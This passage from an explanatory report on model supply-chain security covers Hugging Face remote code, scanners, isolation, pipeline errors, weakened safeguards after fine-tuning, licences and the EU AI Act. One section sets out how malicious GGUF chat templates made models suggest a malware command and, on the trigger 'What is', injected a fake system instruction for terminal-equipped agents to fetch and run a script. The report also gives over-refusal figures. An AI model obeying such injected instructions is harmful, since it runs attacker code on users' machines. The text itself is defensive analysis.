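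Kellas and colleagues identified formats by file ending, which doesn't show how many repositories need custom code. A program can check a single repository by looking for an `auto_map` entry. If there is one, the user should check whether a newer version of transformers supports the model directly. If no version does, someone should read the Python files before allowing them to run. An agent shouldn't turn on `trust_remote_code` just because a model card says to, since the card comes from the same uploader as the code.

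### Chat templates and the November 2026 finding

A language model receives a conversation as a single text. The chat template is a small program, stored with the model, that builds this text from the separate messages and marks where each turn begins and ends. It can also add sentences that the model receives as part of the conversation but the user doesn't see in the chat window.

*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports on a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on November 26. The scan found five malicious GGUF models, which had 2,428 downloads by the next day. Two accounts, `Mir2k` and `timdedid`, presented them as "uncensored" versions of language models, meaning they would answer requests that the originals would refuse.

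The two models from `Mir2k` accounted for 1,946 of the downloads. Each file had a Windows program attached after the weights, in a part of the file that software such as llama.cpp doesn't read. Loading the model didn't start the program, but the template instructed the model to begin every answer with a command that would start it if the user copied and ran it. According to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), the program could steal saved browser passwords, record what the user typed and watch through the webcam.

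The three models from `timdedid` targeted agents. If the latest message contained "What is", the template added a fake system instruction for an agent with terminal access to download and run a script. The attack could work only if the model followed the instruction and the agent had permission to run commands. Düzgün couldn't obtain the script, so its purpose is unknown.

The "2400+ victims" in the report's title is too strong a claim, because the figure counts downloads. Düzgün explains in the text that downloads aren't people and that a download alone didn't infect anyone. The number of infected computers is unknown. 黃 reports in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬* that Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by November 29, when the download count had reached 2,807. That day, KIberblick found a copy of one file still available on Ollama, another service that distributes models.

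A safe weight format blocks only half of this attack. The safetensors loader would have rejected a file with a program attached to the end, but a safetensors repository keeps the template in a separate text file, usually `tokenizer_config.json` or `chat_template.jinja`, which can contain the same instructions. The templates in the five models added text to a conversation, which templates are supposed to do, so they exploited no bug. The harm would have come later, when a person or an agent acted on the result.

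According to JFrog, only one publicly known bug lets a GGUF file's template run code directly when the file is loaded, and it affects versions of the llama-cpp-python library before 0.2.72. Updating the library fixes that bug but doesn't stop a template from adding instructions to the prompt.

A test on labelled examples might have exposed the `Mir2k` models, because every answer began with a strange command. The same test could easily have missed the `timdedid` models if none of the test messages contained "What is", or if the tester didn't give the model terminal access.

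Chat templates are usually short enough to read, so the user can compare a model's template with the one in the original developer's repository and ask why any sentence was added. A simpler option is to replace the stored template with the original developer's, which llama.cpp, for instance, allows.

### Why five in 3.27 million says little about the risk

Five harmful repositories among 3,273,389 is about one in 650,000. That would be the risk of a single choice if a selector picked a repository completely at random, which no useful selector does. The risk is

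$$R = \sum_{i \in H} p_i,$$

where $H$ is the set of harmful repositories and $p_i$ is the chance that the selector picks repository $i$. An attacker can increase $p_i$ by copying a popular name, inflating the download count or writing an attractive description. On the day the fake Privacy Filter led the trending list, a selector that picked at random from the top ten would have had a 10% chance of choosing it.

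People looking for a particular kind of model also choose from a much smaller group. All five repositories were among the 226,310 GGUF models, a share of about one in 45,000. The share would have been higher among uncensored versions of recent Qwen models. `Mir2k` had also created 12 empty repositories named after expected models, such as `Qwen4-27B`, probably to catch users searching for a new release.

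The count also covers only GGUF models that were online on one day, so it leaves out the fake Llama repositories that Hugging Face had disabled two days earlier. TechRadar reports that most of the activity in the game-cheat campaign came on November 29 and 30, after the scan.

An average user was very unlikely to encounter these five models. Their 2,428 downloads are a tiny fraction of the more than 2.1 billion a month that popular repositories containing pickle files had in March 2025. But a service that lets agents choose models automatically may make many more choices than a person. If one choice in 10,000 were harmful, a service making 1,000 choices a day would pick a harmful repository about every ten days.

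### Fixing the version

The `Mir2k` models show why the version matters. The account uploaded them on November 22 and 24 with harmless templates, then replaced the templates with malicious ones on November 26. A program that always loaded the latest version would have switched to the malicious template without any change to its code. Specifying an earlier commit hash would have kept the harmless template, although the downloaded file would still have contained the hidden program.

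The drawback of fixing a version is that the user doesn't receive corrections automatically and has to review updates from time to time.

In transformers, a cautious way of loading a model looks like this:

```python
model = AutoModel.from_pretrained(
    "anna/german-calls",
    revision="<full commit hash>",
    use_safetensors=True,
    trust_remote_code=False,
)
```

The last line only states the default, but it makes any later change easy to notice. If the user allows custom code from a different repository than the weights, they need to pin its version separately with `code_revision`.

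### What the Hub's scanners check

Hugging Face runs several scanners on uploaded files and displays the results on the Hub. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the antivirus program ClamAV runs every time an uploader changes a repository. Cisco supplies an updated version of ClamAV for this purpose. If a scanner marks any file as unsafe, the repository displays a warning.

ClamAV detects many dangerous files but not pickle exploits, as Hugging Face acknowledged while it was still developing safetensors. A second scanner therefore lists the functions that each pickle file would import, so that a user can spot suspicious ones. A third, from JFrog, aims to reduce false alarms, because code inside a model file isn't always malicious, as Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* points out. A fourth, from Protect AI, covers exploits in pickle, Keras and other formats, according to Hugging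 Face.

Hugging Face's pickle scanner can raise false alarms. It flagged suspicious imports in flair's `ner-english-fast`, a model with over a million downloads that finds names in English text. Kellas and colleagues concluded that the model was harmless, but only after reviewing its operations and then the flair library's source code. Few users could do that, and those who see many false alarms will probably start to ignore the warnings.

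The scanners also miss things. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) and Kellas and colleagues both report getting harmful test files past scanners. Hugging Face gave no warning about the second fake Llama repository, which had no weights.

A missing badge doesn't mean that a file is clean. The scan may not have started, may still be running, or may have failed. Large files may not be scanned, because Hugging Face's documentation gave a limit of under 2 GB by late November 2026, according to KIberblick. Even at four bits per parameter, the weights of a nine-billion-parameter model take up about 4.5 GB, so a single file containing them would be over the limit. A program should stop if the result is "unsafe", and treat the file's safety as unknown if the result is "no problem found" or there is no result.

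### Isolation from the network and credentials

Isolation limits the damage when every earlier check has failed. The user downloads the files first, then runs the model in an environment that has no network connection, no passwords or access tokens, and no access to other folders. With Docker, a common program for running software in separate containers, the command could be:

```
docker run --rm --network none --read-only --tmpfs /tmp \
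  -v /models/german-calls:/model:ro model-runner
```

Here, `model-runner` stands for software the user has prepared in advance. The container can read the model's folder but can't change it, and Docker deletes the container afterwards. A container shares the operating system's core with the rest of the computer, so a virtual machine is a stronger barrier against files the user strongly distrusts.

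Allowing connections only to the Hub isn't safe enough, because a malicious model can send stolen data there, as the fake Llama model did. The leak of that model's maker's keys also shows why credentials shouldn't be on the machine that loads an untrusted model. If a model requires a login to download, the user can supply a token for the download and remove it before loading anything.

The table shows how three of the precautions work against different attacks.

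| Attack | Accept only safetensors | Leave custom code off | Run the model in isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious pickle file | Prevents it | No effect | Limits the damage |
| Malicious custom code | No effect | Prevents it | Limits the damage |
| Script that the model card tells the user to run | No effect | No effect | Helps only if the script runs there too |
| Template that makes the model suggest a command | No effect | No effect | Helps only if the command runs there too |
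| Template that gives an agent instructions | No effect | No effect | Helps only if the agent's terminal is isolated too |

The last two rows are easy to overlook. A model can run in a sealed container while the agent that reads its answers has a terminal on the user's normal computer. The agent's terminal therefore needs its own isolation, and the agent should ask before running commands. 黃 passes on advice to switch off any option that lets an agent run commands without confirmation. Confirmation works only if the user reads the command. A user who copies a command from a chat window into their own terminal also bypasses the isolation.

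How much effort a user puts into isolation should depend on the model. Isolation adds fairly little protection for a safetensors model of a standard design that comes from a confirmed developer and uses that developer's own template, but it is the main protection against a stranger's pickle file or custom code. If a user can't set up isolation, a hosted copy is safer for their computer, but it is suitable only for input that isn't confidential.

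## Judging the assembled system: errors, missing safeguards and licences

To handle the German customer calls, a speech recogniser transcribes each recording, a second model removes names and addresses, a third sorts the text by subject, and a controller writes a report for the manager. The report can be wrong even if every model is genuine, runs safely and passes its own tests.

### How errors add up

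Suppose each of the four steps is right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, all four are right in only

$$0.9^4 \approx 0.66$$

of cases, or about two calls in three. For the whole chain to reach 90%, each step would have to be right about 97.4% of the time.

In practice, errors are rarely independent. If every step failed on the same badly recorded calls, the chain would be right 90% of the time. If no two steps ever failed on the same call, it would be right only 60% of the time. A step may also do worse in the chain than in its own test. For example, a classifier that scored 90% on transcripts typed by people may score lower on transcripts full of misheard words. But some errors do no harm, such as a misspelled street name that doesn't change the subject of a call. The developer therefore can't calculate the chain's accuracy from the separate scores and has to test the whole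 chain.

### Mismatches that cause no error message

Software usually stops if a file is missing, but it often keeps running if the data has the right form and the wrong content. A speech recogniser built for 16,000 audio samples per second may accept a phone recording with 8,000, and the model then receives speech at double speed unless other code converts the recording. A model that learned to remove English addresses may return a German text with the addresses still in it. If a classifier returns `LABEL_3`, the software can match it to any list of six subjects, so a list in the wrong order can produce the wrong subject without an error.

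The parent model is a poor guide to what a derived model can handle. Laufer and colleagues found that the task tag differed between parent and derived model in 23% of pairs. Derived models also tended to list far fewer languages than their parents, with a strong shift towards English. Some of these differences may only reflect careless metadata, but someone choosing a model still shouldn't assume that a finetune of a multilingual model works well in German.

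Suppose the system processes 200 calls, and the recogniser returns empty text for 20 quiet recordings. The classifier has to pick one of six subjects for every text, and it labels each empty one "billing". Of the other 180 calls, 50 are about delivery and 42 about billing. The controller writes: "All 200 calls were transcribed and sorted. Billing was the most common subject, with 62 calls." The report reads well and its total matches the classifier's output, so the manager has no reason to doubt it. HuggingGPT's controller made a similar mistake when it described a dubbed video that no step had produced.

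Several cheap checks would have caught this or related faults:

| Check | What it catches |
|---|---|
| Count the items that enter and leave each step, and stop on empty outputs | The 20 missing transcripts |
| Have ordinary code, not the controller, write the totals and the list of failed steps | The claim that the system transcribed all 200 calls |
| Run one input with a known answer through each model at the start | A wrong sampling rate, language or label order |
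| Let the classifier return "unclear" | Subjects assigned to texts that contain no subject |
| Have a person listen to 50 calls and compare them with the final result | Faults that nobody expected |

If the last check gives a poor result, the developer can look for the weak step by correcting one step's output by hand and running the rest again. If four independent steps are each 90% accurate, correcting every transcript would raise the chain's accuracy from 66% to 73%. On 50 calls, that is only three or four more correct results, which could easily be luck. A jump to 90% would clearly point to the recogniser as the weak step.

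### Safeguards that further training weakens

Developers of chat models usually train them to refuse some requests, such as for help breaking into a computer. This behaviour is stored in the weights, so further training can weaken it, even if the new data are harmless. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) gives an example from GPT-4o-mini, a closed OpenAI model. After further training on Dolly, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers, the model produced a threat to kill the user for voting, which the original model had not. Open models also became more toxic. The toxicity test excluded refusals, so a model can refuse most harmful requests and still respond very badly to the rest.

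Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested models that other people had derived from two small language models and published on the Hub. They compared each with the official version that the original developer had trained to follow instructions. The safety score is the share of harmful requests that a model handled safely, averaged over five tests. A second score falls when a model refuses too many harmless requests that sound risky. The table shows six of the models.

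| Parent and purpose of the derived model | Change in safety, points | Change in harmless requests accepted, points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, conversation, trained on a content-safety dataset | −14.2 | −0.8 |
| Llama, refusals deliberately removed | −1.9 | −2.0 |
| Llama, step-by-step reasoning | +6.2 | −0.5 |
| Qwen, programming | −13.5 | −9.0 |
| Qwen, trained on harmful data | −2.7 | −18.6 |
| Qwen, function calling | +18.5 | −29.7 |

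A model's stated purpose was a poor guide to how safely it behaved. The model trained on a content-safety dataset lost far more safety than the one whose maker set out to remove refusals. The function-calling model handled more harmful requests safely, but it also refused many more harmless ones, which would make it annoying in a product.

Han and Takahashi report an average safety loss of 4.9 points for the Llama group and a gain of 0.7 for the Qwen group. The Llama average includes Meta's own base model. Without it, the loss is about 3.1 points, mostly from the model trained on the content-safety dataset. That model may have started from the base version and so never had the official model's safeguards, but a user would face the same risk either way.

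Differences of two or three points mean little here. Three language models judged the answers by majority vote, and in a check on about 280,000 answers, all three agreed on only 22%. The researchers also picked the tested models by hand, mostly from those with informative cards, so the averages don't represent the whole Hub.

Other evidence suggests that the effect is hard to predict. *SafeTune* (2026) tested several models after one pass of training on harmless data from different fields, such as law and medicine. Training changed a model's combined refusal score by as much as 64.5 points, but training on code hardly changed one of the models. The seven tests behind the score sometimes disagreed enough to reverse the conclusion. The paper recommends measuring the safeguards of each model someone plans to use, because the subject of the training data doesn't show how much they have changed.

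Few cards help with this. Han and Takahashi searched the cards of 2,688 models derived from four small language models for relevant keywords, then used a language model to classify the matches. It classified 147 of them, or 5.5% of all the models, as documenting something about safety. For models derived from the larger Llama-3.1-8B, the share was 9.7%. These figures include cards that announce the removal of refusals, so even fewer would warn a user about an accidental loss.

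A developer should therefore send the exact model a few dozen harmful and a few dozen harmless requests, using the same instructions the model will have in the product. A separate filter on the system's inputs and outputs also helps, because its protection doesn't depend on how the model's weights were changed. Models that are harmless on their own can be harmful in combination, so the developer needs to repeat the test on the whole system.

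### How licences change from parent to derived model

Laufer and colleagues compared the licences of 320,065 parent–child pairs and found a change in about 48,000 of them (14.98%). Most changes went from stricter terms to looser ones. For example, Google's Gemma licence requires anyone who passes on a derived model to include a copy of the agreement, and it bans certain uses, such as generating pornography. When a Gemma model's child had a different licence, that licence was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, which contain no such bans. Some models under a non-commercial licence had children under MIT, which allows sale.

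An uploader generally can't grant rights that the parent model's licence withheld. Laufer and colleagues suggest that pressure towards openness outweighs the fear of legal enforcement. But uploaders entering "Apache 2.0" out of habit would produce much the same pattern, and the metadata isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Either way, a filter for "commercial use allowed" will accept the child model because it checks only the child's licence, not the parent's.

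Derived models tend to have less documentation as well as fewer restrictions. On average, the parent model's card was about twice as long as the child's, and about 30% of derived models had cards with wording such as "automatically generated". A warning or condition on the original card can therefore disappear within one generation.

Even a correct licence tag may not be enough. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) checked 4,077 models tagged MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD-3-Clause in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*. These licences let people reuse a model freely if they keep the licence text and the copyright notice. But 95.8% of the repositories lacked the full licence text, and only 3.2% had both the text and a notice. By comparison, 74.2% of applications on GitHub passed the same test. When a model did include both, only 5.75% of the applications that used it kept its notice.

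Jewitt and colleagues argue that reuse without these documents may fall outside the licence, which would leave the user without permission. That is a strict reading. Someone who tags their own model "MIT" has shown that they want others to use it and seems unlikely to sue. The risk is greater when a stranger has derived the model from a company's work and added the tag.

A program should read the licence of every declared ancestor of a model and follow the strictest terms until a person has checked them. It should also save the licence text with the model. The strictest terms among the four models should apply to the whole system, because one non-commercial model would stop the developer from selling the product.

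### Cards, use policies and licences

In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue that three documents have to work together: the model card; an acceptable use policy, which limits what users may do with the model; and the licence, which can make those limits legally binding. They examined the 500 most downloaded open-weight foundation models on January 11, 2026.

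| What the model had | Share of the 500 |
|---|---|
| A model card | 99.6% |
| A stated licence | 85.0% |
| Safety-related fields | 75.2% |
| An acceptable use policy | 21.2% |

The 75.2% is far above Han and Takahashi's 5.5%, partly because it comes from popular models. Chae and colleagues also relied on safety-related keywords, so even a general disclaimer could count. Among the 500, downloads were practically unrelated to how much a card contained on these topics.

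The documents can also contradict each other. Alibaba releases most of its Qwen models, which make up 19.2% of the sample, under Apache 2.0. Its website has a usage policy, but neither the model cards nor the licences refer to it. Chae and colleagues point out that Apache 2.0 grants broad rights without limits on use, so it conflicts with such a policy and may override it. US courts have also been sceptical of terms that users could find only by following a link.

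Chae and colleagues propose a card that records which other models and synthetic data shaped the model, how its developers trained it to behave safely, and how it responded to realistic attempts at misuse. They also propose a version of Apache 2.0 rewritten for AI models, with a use policy attached. In response to the concern that developers will describe their own models too favourably, they argue that a misleading account is harder to keep up across three documents and that outside audits can help. They acknowledge that a licence is hard to enforce across borders, and suggest that platforms could ask for consent before a download and act on reports of misuse.

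The case for consistency is strong, but there is little evidence that the full proposal would reduce misuse. Chae and colleagues list measuring this as future work. The legal basis is also uncertain. They note that model weights may not qualify for copyright, which would weaken any licence that depends on it. Their draft also covers other rights, but a court would still have to accept that those rights exist.

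### Who answers for an automatically chosen model

An AI agent can't pay a fine or appear in court, so responsibility for its choice falls on people and companies. The table gives a rough division, which national law and contracts can change.

| Party | What it controls | What it mainly answers for |
|---|---|---|
| Uploader | Training, model card and licence | False statements and breaches of the parent's licence |
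| Hugging Face | What stays online and how search ranks it | Its response to reports; its liability for uploaders' breaches is less clear |
| Developer | The models or the selector, the tests and the safeguards around them | How the finished system behaves |
| User | The request and what happens to the result | Deliberate misuse |

In practice, the developer carries most of the risk. The MIT and Apache licences offer a model "as is", without a warranty, and an anonymous uploader may be impossible to find. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) adds that accountability weakens each time someone modifies a model and uploads it again. A developer who lets an agent choose a model should at least have it record the repository, the commit hash, the card and licence as they stood that day, and the reason for the choice. Without this record, nobody can work out later which model caused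 any harm.

#### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places duties on several of these parties, and *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) summarises those most relevant to the Hub. Since August 2025, whoever releases a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, has had to provide technical documentation, information for developers who build on it, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Free and open-source models are exempt from the first two unless they pose a "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models. The European Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2, 2026.

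Someone who modifies a general-purpose model doesn't automatically take on all these duties. In non-binding guidelines from July 2025, the Commission suggested treating the modifier as the provider of a new model if the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Most finetunes on the Hub presumably use far less.

Developers who build a model into a product have had separate duties since August 2, 2026. They must make it clear when people are dealing with an AI system, and they must mark generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. Developers of systems already on the market had until December 2, 2026, to add the marking. The Act also requires disclosure of deep fakes. Stricter rules for high-risk uses follow in 2027 and 2028.

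Uploaders sometimes misunderstand these rules. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues cite a card that says its model isn't general-purpose because its training used too little computing power. The computing-power threshold comes from the Commission's guidelines, not from the Act. Even if the uploader is right, a developer who puts the model in a chatbot still has to tell people they are talking to a machine.

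The open-source exemption also creates a problem for Chae and colleagues' proposal. According to Mojica-Hanke and colleagues, a model qualifies only if its licence allows use without restrictions. An uploader who attaches a binding use policy might therefore lose the exemption and have to write more documentation. Chae and colleagues designed their card to fit those requirements, but a volunteer may still prefer an unrestricted licence.

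Cards offer little help with complying with the Act. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found relevant mentions of it in 1,394 of more than 4.2 million cards for models, datasets and Spaces. Most were short statements that the uploader complied or that someone else was responsible, with little about how anyone had complied. Stating that users are responsible presumably doesn't cancel a duty the Act places on the uploader.

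### The case for and against platform moderation

Hugging Face can act on thousands of repositories at once, which no individual developer can do. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) identified 12,360 repositories published between January 2024 and March 2026 that were connected with the deliberate removal of safeguards. They included 3,471 original models and 8,164 compressed copies. Three accounts had made 52% of the copies, so acting against a few accounts could remove a large share of them. One of those accounts, which had 936 copies, has since disappeared from the Hub.

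A model remains available after the original is deleted, because each original in the same data had 2.4 compressed copies on average, often under other people's accounts. Copies also exist on Ollama. Among 1,643 applications on GitHub that used such models, 43% mentioned Ollama in their documentation and 14% mentioned downloading directly from Hugging Face. Strict moderation only on the Hub might mainly move people to other sites.

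Deciding what to remove is also hard. 10a Labs classified 25% of the applications as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous, meaning they could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. Screening models by name and description would miss cases like the Qwen programming model, whose safety score fell by 13.5 points although nothing in its stated purpose suggested a drop.

User reports are an unreliable substitute. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found 15 discussions on the Hub that alleged a breach of the AI Act. One person started ten of them, and other users reported that person as a spammer in three cases. Moderation also gives the platform's owner power over competitors, which will be a bigger concern if Nvidia completes its purchase of Hugging Face.

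Automatic checks would avoid some of these problems. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues suggest that the Hub could detect missing compliance information and prompt the uploader to add it, much as GitHub warns developers about insecure components. The Hub could also show a warning when a derived model's licence is looser than its parent's, since it already stores both licences and the link between the models. The warning would not require judging the uploader's intentions, and a selector could read it before choosing a model.
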